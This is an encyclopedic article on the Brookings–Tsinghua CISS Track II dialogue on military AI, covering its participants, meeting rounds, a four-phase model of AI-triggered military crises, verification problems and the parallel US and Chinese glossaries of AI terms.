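# The Brookings–Tsinghua CISS dialogue on AI and national security

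## What the dialogue is, who takes part and how it works

The Brookings–Tsinghua CISS dialogue is a series of closed meetings at which American and Chinese experts discuss the uses of artificial intelligence in war and national security, and their risks. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, runs it with the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a think tank at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The first round took place in October 2019, and Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, counted 14 rounds by June 2026. Brookings calls the subject AI and "national security", while CISS calls the same meetings a dialogue on AI and "international security".

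The dialogue is an example of Track II talks, in which experts and former officials discuss policy without representing their governments. Track I talks are held between governments by serving officials. Participants in Track II talks cannot commit a state to anything, which R. David Edelman, an American member of the dialogue who used to work in government, counts among the format's advantages. He said in Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that people can explore where policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability" and remain free to pick up an idea or walk away. He added that serving officials have no time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies of every question. Ryan Hass, the Brookings scholar interviewing him, said he had met scepticism about Track II both in government and since leaving.

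### How it began

When the teams first met, the US and Chinese governments had no sustained exchange on AI and national security, as John Allen, then president of Brookings, noted in Fu and Allen's paired essays, *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (2020). Official talks on AI began only in May 2024.

Chris Meserole, who helped to set up the dialogue while at Brookings, explained why in a public Brookings webinar, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). By about 2018 people in Washington and Beijing were talking about an AI arms race, partly because AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, had beaten the best human players. Meserole feared a familiar pattern in which one state invests heavily in a new military technology, its rival does the same, and the two drift into a conflict neither wanted because they have no channel for explaining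 their intentions. He took the two-country format from nuclear history, where, on his reading, norms against proliferation formed first between the superpowers and then spread to other states.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, recalled that the dialogue grew out of a session on AI in July 2019 at Tsinghua's World Peace Forum, an annual security conference. Afterwards Brookings asked Fu Ying, the chair of CISS and a former vice minister of foreign affairs, whether the two institutions could hold their own dialogue. The first round took place that October.

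The early rounds dealt mostly with AI-enabled weapon systems, which use AI for some function, such as recognising targets, whether or not a human decides to fire. The teams assessed these weapons against two rules of the law of war, distinction (attacking only military targets) and proportionality (not causing civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain). They also looked for confidence-building measures, such as advance notice of a military exercise, that make one state's conduct easier for another to understand.

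The agenda has widened since then. CISS (2024) reported that the eleventh round, in Venice, included sessions on the risks of advanced AI and on disinformation. At the twelfth, in Munich, the two sides proposed 20 terms for AI risks and defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). CISS (2025) reported that the Dubai round covered "loss of control", broadly a situation in which humans can no longer direct or oversee an AI system. The most recent numbered round continued with that subject and added biological security, according to CISS (2026).

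### Institutions, funders and participants

CISS was founded on 7 November 2018, according to its *External Security Risks for China 2026* (2026), so it was less than a year old at the first round. Two private organisations funded the dialogue, according to Brookings' April 2024 commentary *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. One is the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank that publishes *Noema*, the magazine in which the Fu and Allen essays appeared. The other is the Minderoo Foundation, the philanthropy of the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest. In 2020 Fu and Allen listed both as organisers alongside Brookings and CISS. At the January 2025 webinar the American side thanked only Minderoo and said that the dialogue would not be possible without it. Forrest opened that event by promoting a cause of his own, under the slogan "no harm to citizens", but his hosts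 were careful to say that Brookings is independent and that speakers' views were their own.

John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general who had commanded NATO's force in Afghanistan, chaired the American side, and CISS (2022) still named him as chair at the sixth round. After Allen left Brookings in 2022, Colin Kahl, under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, took over the leadership. Kahl addressed the eighth round in September 2023. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, has been project lead and a regular moderator. Meserole ran Brookings' initiative on AI and emerging technology and now heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Melanie Sisson, a fellow at Brookings' centre for security, strategy and technology, moderated the Venice session on advanced AI and has written about how a military crisis could begin with an AI system. Edelman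 directs a project on technology and national security at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

The American team also includes people from industry. Michael Sellitto of the AI company Anthropic moderated a session on military scenarios in Milan, CISS (2023) reported, and he spoke again in Bali the following June.

Besides serving as vice minister, Fu Ying had been ambassador to Britain, Australia and the Philippines and had chaired the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature, according to the author's note in her *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*. Xiao Qian has taken part from the start. Sun Chenghao and Dong Ting are fellows at CISS. Dong, who works on technology and non-traditional security, joined the dialogue in September 2023 through the group that compares definitions. Members from other Beijing institutions include Qi Haotian, who teaches international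 relations at Peking University, and Li Qiang, who directs the Military Law Institute at the China University of Political Science and Law. CISS's interim report, *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), lists 17 people and adds "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". Xiao has said the Chinese side has a pool of nearly 30 experts, not all of whom can attend each time.

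### The rounds

CISS has given exact dates for the first five rounds and posted notices of most later ones. The date of the ninth round comes from Brookings. The attendance figures come from CISS and include both teams and, in some cases, guests.

| Round | Place | Date | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beijing | 23 October 2019 | not known |
| 2 | Munich | 14 February 2020 | not known |
| 3 | online | 31 October 2020 | not known |
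| 4 | online | 20 April 2021 | not known |
| 5 | online | 30 October 2021 | more than 20 |
| 6 | online | 7 April 2022 | more than 30 |
| 7 | not known | between April 2022 and August 2023 | not known |
| 8 | Milan | 29 September 2023 | more than 30 |
| 9 | Munich | 18 February 2024 | not known |
| 10 | Bali | 16–17 June 2024 | more than 30 |
| 11 | Venice | 7 October 2024 | more than 30 |
| 12 | Munich | 13–14 February 2025 | not known |
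| 13 | Dubai | 15–16 November 2025 | more than 30 |
| 14 | Munich | 11–12 February 2026 | more than 40 |
| number not known | Geneva | 17 June 2026 | not known |
| number not known | New York | between 23 and 27 September 2026 | not known |

The exact date of the seventh round is unclear, but it took place before CISS published a notice in August 2023 counting seven rounds so far. CISS says the working group on terminology was founded at that round. Xiao and Zhu (2024) wrote in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the teams kept up two dialogues a year even at the lowest point of relations between the two countries. This is nearly right, but the teams held only one round in the seventeen months between the sixth and eighth.

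The two institutions have met at least twice since the fourteenth round. CISS reported a Track II meeting with Brookings in Geneva in June 2026 and lists "Tsinghua-Brookings Track II dialogues" during a visit to New York in September. It is unclear whether either counts as a fifteenth round.

Brookings says that the teams meet in "neutral countries", which is loosely true. The first round was in Beijing, the September 2026 meeting was in New York, and Germany and Italy, where other rounds took place, are American allies. But from the second round to the fourteenth, no in-person round whose location is known took place in China or the United States. The teams have met repeatedly in Munich because they can meet around the Munich Security Conference, which draws officials and experts from both countries every February.

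### From a closed meeting to a published text

The teams published nothing for the first fourteen months because they had agreed to keep both the discussions and the findings confidential. They lifted that rule in December 2020 for the Fu and Allen essays. Meserole, who later remembered the silence as lasting a few years, thought that privacy took the pressure off the conversation. He also credited dinners and side conversations at the first in-person meetings with building the personal relationships that kept the teams going through the online rounds during the pandemic.

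Before the early rounds, each side sent the other memos on the topics for discussion. Meserole most valued the memos that described how AI systems fail. If a government believes that its rival does not understand those failures and will rush unsafe systems into service, it has a reason to cut corners itself. A memo from the rival's experts describing the same failures weakens that reason, at least among the people who read it.

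Participants also work through hypothetical cases in the meetings. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designs many of them, told the Brookings webinar that she writes each one so that either country's system could be the one that fails, and that Americans and Chinese play on the same team at in-person rounds. The Chinese side writes scenarios too, and Schneider found that the differences between the two sides' choices showed what each feared most. The terminology group works on definitions between rounds and held its second video meeting ten days before the Milan round, according to CISS (2023).

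The dialogue's publications carry the names of individual authors or of one side's team. Fu and Allen wrote separate essays in 2020, and Allen added that the shared understandings in them were those of the experts involved, not necessarily of their governments. The glossaries of AI terms have separate American and Chinese lists. In Milan the teams planned a report on their joint results, but in April 2024 each institution published its own account. Brookings reported a common understanding that humans must keep the final decision to use nuclear weapons, but the interim report from CISS does not mention nuclear weapons. When only one side has described an agreement, the other may describe it differently or not mention it.

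The main publications with a known date are these:

- December 2020: the Fu and Allen essays on AI-enabled weapons, law and human oversight.
- April 2024: the CISS interim report on the first nine rounds.
- April 2024: the Brookings commentary on the same period.
- August 2024: the first parallel glossaries, on both institutions' websites.
- March 2025: the CISS report on terms for AI risks.
- February 2026: Brookings essays on AI risks from non-state actors, which appear in the listing of ThinkTankWeekly's *AI risks from non-state actors* (2026); the fourteenth round discussed the same subject that month.
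- June 2026: five essays by Chinese members, with an introduction in which Xiao and colleagues count three terminology reports so far.

### Ties to the two governments

The confidentiality rule closed the dialogue to the public, but governments could still follow it. Xiao and Zhu wrote that the two think tanks invited official observers and sent government departments summary reports and progress updates. In September 2025 Xiao and Edelman presented the project's progress at a Minderoo roundtable in New York. The guests included government representatives from the United States, Britain, Kenya and Denmark, according to CISS (2025).

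The Americans are connected to government mostly through past jobs. Kahl ran policy at the Pentagon. According to Edelman, Hass in effect ran Xi Jinping's last state visit to the United States. Edelman worked for years in a United Nations expert group on cybersecurity. People with such careers know what officials need and whom to call, but their influence probably depends on who holds office. Kahl served under Biden, and the Trump administration has less reason to listen to him. At least one participant still worked inside a government institution. CISS (2024) reported that Jackie Kerr, who moderated the session on terms in Bali together with Dong Ting, was a researcher at the National Defense University, part of the US Department of Defense.

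On the Chinese side, the institution itself has official ties. CISS says it "serves China's foreign policy and national security endeavors". The head of its management committee is a deputy secretary of Tsinghua's Communist Party committee, according to CISS's list of officers. CISS relies mainly on donations but also invites commissions for research on subjects such as major-power relations, according to its *Support Us* page. Its director, Da Wei, who spoke at the Dubai round, worked for over two decades at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state research institute, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Da Wei*.

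The Chinese side also has military links. Zhu Qichao, the Chinese project lead in 2021 and 2022, was deputy director of an institute at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the People's Liberation Army (PLA). He gave closing remarks in Milan in 2023 but is not on the team list that CISS published the next spring. That list includes two retired senior colonels who had worked at the PLA's National Defense University. Experts from that university also attended AI seminars that CISS held in Beijing in April 2024 and May 2026.

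The dialogue is unofficial in that no participant can bind either state, but that does not make the participants independent of their governments, especially on the Chinese side. CISS has a Party official over it and a stated duty to serve state policy, so it is unlikely to publish a position to which Beijing objects. Its agreement to a principle is therefore probably fair evidence that the Chinese government can accept the wording, whereas American agreement is evidence of what a group of well-connected former officials and academics think. Official and unofficial roles can also be very close. In Geneva in June 2026, Xiao Qian drew on official Chinese documents to set out China's understanding of key terms in military AI at a United Nations consultation, and on the consultation's last day her delegation held its Track II meeting with Brookings.

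## The work on AI in military systems

In the December 2020 essays by Fu and Allen, Allen listed the four questions that the teams took up in the first three rounds:

- **Off-limits targets.** Should states bar AI-enabled weapons from certain targets, or from whole areas ("AI-free zones")?
- **Proportionality and human oversight.** How can states keep an AI-enabled attack in proportion, and people in charge of it, so that a clash does not escalate by accident?
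- **Off-limits data.** Should there be limits on the data that militaries use to train these weapons? Should states agree not to corrupt each other's training data, which could make a system take civilian targets for military ones?
- **Norm-building.** What part should the United States and China play in setting international norms?

Both teams affirmed three points. First, AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, especially distinction and proportionality, and states should train the people who develop and operate them and hold those people responsible. Second, the weapons should work under "appropriate human oversight or control". Third, the two sides should keep talking. These commitments are modest, since distinction and proportionality already bound both states and each side can decide how much oversight is "appropriate". The part about developers goes further, because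 it makes engineers answerable as well as the soldiers who use the weapons.

Fu Ying reported in her essay that both sides agreed on the need for restraint. She then went further, writing that countries should prohibit decision-support systems "not cognizant of responsibility or risk", an idea that does not appear in Allen's essay. She did not explain how to tell whether software meets that test.

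Fu attributed several other ideas to the Chinese side alone. Chinese experts wanted a threshold for human involvement because a weapon can hardly judge which attacks are necessary and balanced. They also proposed grading weapons by autonomy to fix the role of humans at each level. One example had five levels: semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. Fu did not define the levels, and it is unclear from the names why "partially" ranks above "semi". Still, such a scale would let negotiators restrict the most autonomous weapons without restricting the rest.

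### Why Fu Ying did not expect a ban

Some experts want to outlaw all weapons that can find and kill people on their own. Fu thought a global consensus on a total ban would be hard to reach and that any negotiations would drag on. Meanwhile, she thought, AI was advancing so fast that its military use was "all but inevitable". She thought it more practical to hold the new weapons to existing law.

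Her forecast has held up so far. *AutoPractices* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that no legally binding international rules specific to military AI existed as of July 2025. The two countries' reluctance is probably part of the reason. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn described both as increasingly detached from a series of international summits on responsible military AI.

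Allen was more worried about timing. In 2020 most AI-enabled weapons were immature, and he argued that militaries would be less willing to accept limits once they had paid for such systems and built them into their plans. Much of that early opportunity to agree on limits has gone; Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, pointed to the use of AI tools in the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East.

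A year after the essays, Zhu Rongsheng, a researcher at CISS, drew on the first five rounds in a Chinese-language report on military AI and how the two countries might manage it, *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨* (2021). He noted that experienced soldiers and diplomats in the dialogue kept returning to the fear of a war that neither side intended. He cited a war game by the American think tank RAND in which both countries had deployed many unmanned systems in East Asia. The fighting moved too fast for the players to communicate, and they ended up in a local war. Zhu proposed that states adopt restraint and set limits early. He observed that scholars' schemes for grading AI weapons generally forbid AI in nuclear weapons and machines that can change themselves and attack people unaided. His diagnosis was lopsided, since three of the four causes of tension he listed were failings of American policy.

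### A model of how a crisis begins

The most detailed text on military AI to come out of the dialogue is *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, by members of both delegations. It was out by 18 November 2025, two days after the Dubai round ended, when CISS posted Xiao Qian's contribution (2025). In it, Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed a model of what she calls an AI-powered military crisis, a confrontation between states that begins when an AI-enabled military system fails or is used. Colin Kahl, Sun Chenghao and Xiao Qian replied, and Sisson answered them.

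Sisson's model has four phases. In the initiation phase, something goes wrong with an AI system, or a government uses one in a provocative or dangerous way. The action phase is what other states then see the system do. The effect phase is the harm to people, infrastructure, military forces or the environment. In the response phase, the injured state limits the damage, fights back or retaliates. If its response also relies on AI, a second failure can start the cycle again.

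She lists three kinds of technical failure and four kinds of government use that can start a crisis. "Disruption" here means corrupting, distorting, blocking or flooding a system, and "destruction" can be by physical means or by cyberattack. The examples in the table are invented.

| Source | Kind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical failure | Error that engineers can identify | A drone mistakes one type of ship for another because its training images included few of them |
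| Technical failure | Error that they cannot identify, in an opaque or malicious AI model | A drone attacks and nobody can work out why |
| Technical failure | Natural distortion of a signal | A solar storm throws off a drone's navigation and it crosses a border |
| Government use | Intentional disruption | A navy floods a rival's sensors with false ships |
| Government use | Intentional destruction | A government orders an AI-guided strike on a radar station |
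| Government use | Accidental or unauthorised disruption | A jamming test blinds a rival's radar by mistake |
| Government use | Accidental or unauthorised destruction | An officer launches an armed drone without permission |

The boundary between the two groups is blurry. An accidental use is not really a government's decision, and it could be hard to tell from a technical failure. In his reply, Kahl suggests that the two countries begin by agreeing on definitions of the four kinds of use.

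An invented case shows how the phases fit together. Country A's drone is patrolling a disputed strait in heavy rain. Its software was trained on few images of supply ships in such weather, and in the initiation phase it classifies one of country B's supply ships as a missile boat about to fire. In the action phase, the drone attacks. The effect is that ten sailors die and the ship loses power. In the response phase, B sends rescue vessels and shoots down A's other drones in the strait. If B's air defences also use AI, they might mistake an airliner for a drone, which would start another crisis.

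The model's distinction between initiation and action is useful. B's commanders see a missile from A's drone hit their ship, and the attack would look the same if an admiral had ordered it. Better testing in bad weather could have prevented the error. Sisson calls measures that make a crisis less likely "governance" and measures that limit the harm once a crisis has begun, such as an agreed rescue procedure, "preparedness".

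A real case came close to this in 2026. CNN reported that US forces had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because intelligence indicated it was carrying nuclear weapons components, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) reported that an analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence on the cargo, and that officials found the mistake shortly before the planned operation. CNN relied on four anonymous sources.

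In Sisson's terms, the crisis went through initiation but never reached the action phase. If the boarding had gone ahead, China would have seen American sailors carrying out an order, with no outward sign that AI was involved. The case also shows the limits of rules about weapons. As Rosen and Anderson-Samways pointed out in *AI Decision Support Systems*, the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems does not cover software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets.

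### Which dangers should come first?

Governments cannot guard against every kind of failure at once, so Sisson asks how the two countries might agree on priorities. She offers three methods. They could rank dangers by risk, meaning the probability of an event multiplied by its seriousness. They could count the foreseeable scenarios in which each kind of system might cause a crisis. Or they could start with the most technically mature systems, those closest to military use.

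Ranking by risk is fragile, though it sounds the most rigorous, because a change in one probability estimate can reverse the order. In an example with invented numbers, a false alarm in a nuclear warning system has a yearly probability of 0.01 and a seriousness of 1,000, so its risk is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. A drone misidentifying a ship has a yearly probability of 0.1 and a seriousness of 50, so its risk is 0.1 × 50 = 5, and the false alarm ranks first. But if the false alarm's probability is really 0.001, its risk is only 1 and the drone error ranks first.

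The ranking reverses at a probability of 0.005, or one chance in 200 a year. Sisson concedes that there is no widely accepted way to estimate such probabilities, and Sun agrees that data on real military AI failures are too scarce. The seriousness scores also depend partly on judgment. A government that scored the false alarm at 10,000 instead of 1,000 would still rank it first at the lower probability.

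Counting scenarios requires no probabilities, but the count depends on how finely planners divide the cases. They could treat a drone's errors at night, in rain and in crowded waters as one scenario or three. Sisson also acknowledges that no one can foresee every scenario. A technology's maturity is easier to judge, and Sun thinks this method may be the most practical of the three. He worries, however, that an immature technology could come into use suddenly after the two governments had put it at the bottom of the list. He would start with systems close to deployment and keep watching the rest. That seems sensible, since a government has some chance of knowing what its own forces are about to deploy.

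Sisson says there is no basis for trusting any one of the methods more than the others, and that governments could instead put harm to civilians first, regardless of the other scores. The model therefore gives negotiators a common set of questions, but it cannot settle a disagreement about what matters most.

### Why military AI is hard to verify

Kahl's main objection is that even after the two sides have agreed on priorities, each would struggle to verify what the other has. Arms control works best when both sides can see this. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but it cannot show whether a drone's software uses AI. Kahl calls this part of a "double-distinguishability problem". The other part is that the same AI software, such as a cyberattack tool, may run on both civilian and military networks, so an inspector could not separate civilian from military uses.

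To confirm that a weapon obeys a limit, inspectors might need to see its code or how it performs in combat conditions, and that knowledge would also help them defeat it. A state could refuse closer inspection for this reason even if it were complying with the limit. Software also changes quickly, so a drone that met a limit one day could break it after an update the next, and would look the same from outside. This is a serious problem for the five autonomy levels, because a weapon's level would depend largely on its software.

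Kahl therefore suggests less demanding measures. The two countries could draw up a shared list of types of failure and incident. They could exchange their principles for testing AI and documents about the testing process, but not code. Each could notify the other before exercises with drone swarms and report afterwards on safety lessons. They could agree on procedures for communicating when an AI system causes unintended harm, and on ways to confirm that a message or voice on an official line is genuine. He also proposes two pledges in addition to the 2024 Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons. A human would authorise any use of weapons in routine peacetime encounters between the two militaries, and neither side would use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command and communications.

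Sun wants more technical detail. He proposes logs that sort errors by type and effect, and regular reports on cases where a system behaves very differently from what its operators expect. Over time, such records could help separate a model's own limitations from outside causes. They would be most useful to the military that keeps them. A rival that received them in full would learn which conditions defeat the system.

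He also argues that the rules should differ by system. Nuclear command and the identification of targets for lethal attacks need a human who either approves each decision or supervises and can step in. Some surveillance and supply systems could run without constant human control, provided they are reliable and people can later trace what happened. But Sun warns that human control often exists only in name, because the person signs off on the machine's choice with little chance to intervene. He wants militaries to be able to show that the control is real.

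The demand is a good one, but it faces Kahl's problem. Useful evidence might include how many seconds an operator has to decide and how often operators overrule the machine, but militaries are likely to keep such figures secret. By 2026 Sun had become more cautious. In the collection introduced by Xiao and colleagues, he cited the difficulty of verification and the lack of trust, and advised the two governments to build on principles they already share instead of rushing into substantive military talks or technical cooperation. He also called a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

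### Trust or restraint?

Xiao Qian thinks the political problem comes first. She describes it as a security dilemma, the political scientist John Herz's 1950 term for a situation in which states that arm for protection make one another less safe. Meserole feared the same kind of spiral. In Xiao's view, American export controls and talk of winning an AI race make China less safe, and China's rise has done the same to the United States. She calls rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward" and proposes doing it in small steps, including academic discussion of Sisson's rankings.

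Xiao and Sun both call for "red lines", but they mean different things. Sun's are military uses of AI that all major powers would give up, while Xiao's mark off areas too sensitive for cooperation so that the two countries can work together elsewhere, such as on AI safety. Xiao's version is easier to agree on, but it could leave the most dangerous weapons outside the discussion.

Another Chinese member, Qi Haotian of Peking University, doubts that the security dilemma fully describes the situation. Qi (2026) argued in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications* that neither country merely wants to preserve the status quo, since each also hopes AI will change the balance in its favour. If he is right, understanding the other side's intentions better will not always be reassuring.

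Sisson accepted that her model leaves out both the technical detail and the politics. She wrote that she built it because discussions of military AI tend to be either too technical for policymakers or too abstract to act on. She wanted to give people from both countries a way to prepare for agreements "when the time is right", and did not claim that the model could predict anything. That is a fair defence of a simple model, and Kahl used her categories in his list of measures. But with these limits, the model offers little help to governments that want to know what to do now.

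### What could work without verification

Some of these proposals need little or no checking. A shared list of incident types helps both sides understand each other even if one later hides an incident. A method for authenticating messages is useful immediately because the receiver can test each message on arrival. The other side can partly check advance notice of a large drone exercise by watching the area. Documents about testing are weaker evidence because a military can choose which ones to send, but a rival may still learn from them how to test its own systems better.

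Promises about what happens inside a system are hard to verify. An outside observer cannot readily tell whether a human approved a shot, what data trained a weapon or how autonomous it is, so neither military could safely plan on the other keeping such promises. They may still have some value, because they give a country's own officers a rule to follow and make a breach embarrassing if it comes to light.

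Qi's proposal, published in June 2026, avoids much of this difficulty because it would require very little of the two governments. He suggests a channel they would use when something goes wrong with an AI system. Its only purpose would be to establish whether a dangerous anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading", not to resolve the crisis or assign blame. Officials would fill in a short template, prepared in advance, covering the time window, the sector affected, how confident they are about who was responsible, any signs of fakery and what they have done to contain the problem.

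The precedent is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. In the same collection as Sun's essay, Dong Ting of CISS recalled that one important message from Khrushchev took close to twelve hours to receive and decode during the Cuban missile crisis. The two governments set up a direct link the following year. In her account, the link settled none of their disputes, but more than once it gave leaders a few hours to think. She would like leaders to have a similar pause when a fake video threatens to set off a crisis.

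Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, proposed starting more simply, with named contact points in the relevant agencies of each government. She noted that most expertise on advanced AI is in companies and universities, while officials have the authority to act in a crisis. A contact point would need quick access to both. Later in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Lonergan pointed out that the arrangement has no means of verification or enforcement, and considered it a confidence-building measure rather than arms control.

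Without verification, a government could attack on purpose and then claim a malfunction. Even an honest government might have little to report, because engineers can take far longer to explain an error than a crisis allows. The last item in Qi's template, the steps taken to contain the damage, partly addresses both problems. If country A reports that its drone attacked the supply ship by mistake and that it has grounded the rest of the fleet, country B can check whether the drones have left the strait without inspecting any software.

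## The parallel glossaries of AI terms

If Washington tells Beijing that it has lost control of a drone, Beijing needs to know whether the drone has hit the wrong target or can no longer be stopped. The dialogue ran into this problem early. Colin Kahl told the Brookings webinar in January 2025 that the lack of shared definitions had limited how precisely each team could understand the other. Dong Ting recalled that by 2023 everyone agreed on the need to manage AI's risks but kept getting stuck on what those risks were. Some turned out to be familiar cybersecurity risks that AI had made worse.

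The teams responded with parallel glossaries, one by American experts and one by Chinese experts. Each side takes its definitions from its own government's documents where it can. Brookings (2024) says that none of the American definitions is official and that official policy will supersede them. A 14-member group compiled the Chinese list, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). The group included Zhu Qichao and Xie Haibin, both professors at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. Brookings does not name the Americans who compiled its list.

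### How the lists grew

By February 2023 the Chinese side had proposed 64 terms and the American side 42, according to Tsinghua CISS's interim report (2024). The report also says that 25 terms had reached "joint interpretation", a phrase it does not explain. The teams discussed the first six terms in Munich in February 2024: weapons systems, autonomous weapons systems, unmanned systems, lethality, human-machine interaction, and "autonomy and automation". The first full glossaries came out on 30 August 2024. Both use the same 26 headings, from "weapons" to "chain of decision".

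The next stage covered the risk terms from the Munich round of February 2025, where the two sides had defined nine of the 20 proposed. Brookings added nine entries to its list on 15 March, and CISS published its own report a week later. Brookings added one more entry on 20 January 2026. The new entry was almost certainly "loss of control", because CISS posted a report on that term the same day.

The American entries draw on the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, federal technical standards and a few think-tank papers. The Chinese entries draw on a PLA dictionary, a military encyclopaedia and national AI standards. This method depends on governments publishing texts to quote. Jacquelyn Schneider said at the webinar that the United States had publicly set out its policies on military AI, while participants in the dialogue were still waiting for comparable Chinese texts.

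Sometimes one side did not really use the term in the heading. The Chinese group wrote that the nearest Chinese equivalent to "chain of command" is "command relationship". It matched "decision point" with a phrase for the moment when a commander decides, having understood a superior's intentions. The American list defines a decision point as a time and place at which a commander expects to make a key decision. The Americans had similar trouble with "intelligent weapons" and instead defined "intelligence in unmanned systems", using a technical framework from 2008.

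Some entries also include policy positions. The Chinese definition of transparency says that people should be able to understand how an AI system decides and what data it uses, but adds that transparency must not harm national interests. A government could use that condition to refuse the exchanges of testing documents that Kahl has proposed.

### Why there are two lists

Xiao Qian told the webinar that the five recognised nuclear powers had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022, after ten years of difficult talks, and that this had encouraged the teams to seek consensus on a joint glossary of their own. The eventual project was more modest. Hass and Kahl wrote in their April 2024 commentary for Brookings that the teams had compared what their governments' agencies had published, rather than look for "the lowest common denominator of a shared definition".

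This was probably the right choice for an unofficial group. Neither team had the authority to give up its government's definition, and a compromise might have hidden the disagreements that mattered most. Two lists were also quicker to produce than one negotiated text. *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* (Xu, 2025) quotes Dong on a further benefit: "It's about understanding why we define things differently."

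With parallel glossaries, negotiators have no agreed wording to copy into a treaty. Readers also have to find the differences themselves, because neither list includes comments on the other's entries. The glossaries don't include reasons for the differences either, though the teams may have worked these out in their meetings.

Nobody outside the project appears to have published an assessment of the glossaries. Some descriptions of them are misleading. In the state-run newspaper *China Daily*, Xu called them a "shared glossary" that provides a common framework. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation pays for the dialogue, called them a "common glossary" at the webinar. An official who took these descriptions literally might assume the two sides agree on terms they define very differently.

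### Autonomous weapons

The American definition comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapon systems, which was revised in January 2023. Under the directive, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can override it. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, notes that the directive classifies weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. It adds that no international forum has an agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

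The Chinese group quotes a working paper that China submitted in 2022 to United Nations talks on conventional weapons, where, according to SIPRI, governments have debated autonomous weapons since 2013. The paper divides these weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has five traits:

- **Lethality.** It carries enough force to kill.
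- **Full autonomy.** No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the mission.
- **Irreversibility.** Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- **Indiscriminate killing.** It attacks regardless of the conditions, the setting or the target.
- **Evolution.** It learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people predicted.

A hypothetical example shows how far apart the definitions are. A munition circles over a battlefield, searches for enemy radars and attacks any it finds without human approval. Its operator can call it off at any time, and its software does not learn during the mission. Under the American definition, it is clearly an autonomous weapon.

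Under the Chinese definition it is lethal but lacks at least two of the other traits, since the operator can stop it and it does not learn. If it attacks only radars, it is not indiscriminate either. Whether it is fully autonomous is debatable, because the operator could step in but might never do so. The paper says that an unacceptable weapon should have all five traits, so this one does not count as unacceptable.

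Suppose both governments then signed a treaty banning "autonomous weapons", and the United States applied the directive's definition while China banned only the weapons its paper calls unacceptable. The United States would have to give up the munition, but China could keep it. Each could accuse the other of bad faith, although both were following their own published texts.

A treaty that adopted China's five traits would avoid this confusion but ban very little. A weapon that attacks regardless of its target already violates the rule of distinction, and few commanders would want a weapon they could not stop. A manufacturer could also escape the ban by removing a single trait, for example by adding an off switch. China can therefore support such a ban with little effect on its own forces. Under the paper's wording, unacceptable weapons are also "not limited to" these five traits, so China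 could later add a sixth requirement and narrow the ban further.

The paper proposes that acceptable weapons must always stay under human control and comply with the law of war. The group's English version requires them to "allow human intervention at any time", while the Chinese original is stricter and requires that people be able to halt them at any time. Some weapons fit neither category. If the radar-hunting munition had no recall function, it would fail the test for acceptable weapons, but it would not be unacceptable either, because it does not learn. The paper does not say what should happen to such a weapon.

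The comparison is slightly unfair to China, because the two texts have different purposes. The Pentagon's definition determines which weapons are subject to its directive on autonomy, which does not ban them, while the Chinese paper describes what a treaty should prohibit. A Chinese definition of autonomous weapons in general would be a better comparison, but the Chinese glossary does not have one. Its entry on autonomous weapons explains what autonomy is for and argues that a reconnaissance drone, for instance, raises no humanitarian concern however autonomous it is. It also warns that broad bans could weaken countries' legitimate defences.

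The American definition may not last either. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a June 2026 presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. Americans also disagree among themselves. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that the term "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people routinely confuse the directive's categories.

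### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" is a common phrase in debates about autonomous weapons, but neither side's definition is government policy. The American list takes its definition from a 2015 paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. It has three parts: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure the action is lawful; and the weapon's design and testing and the operators' training ensure effective control.

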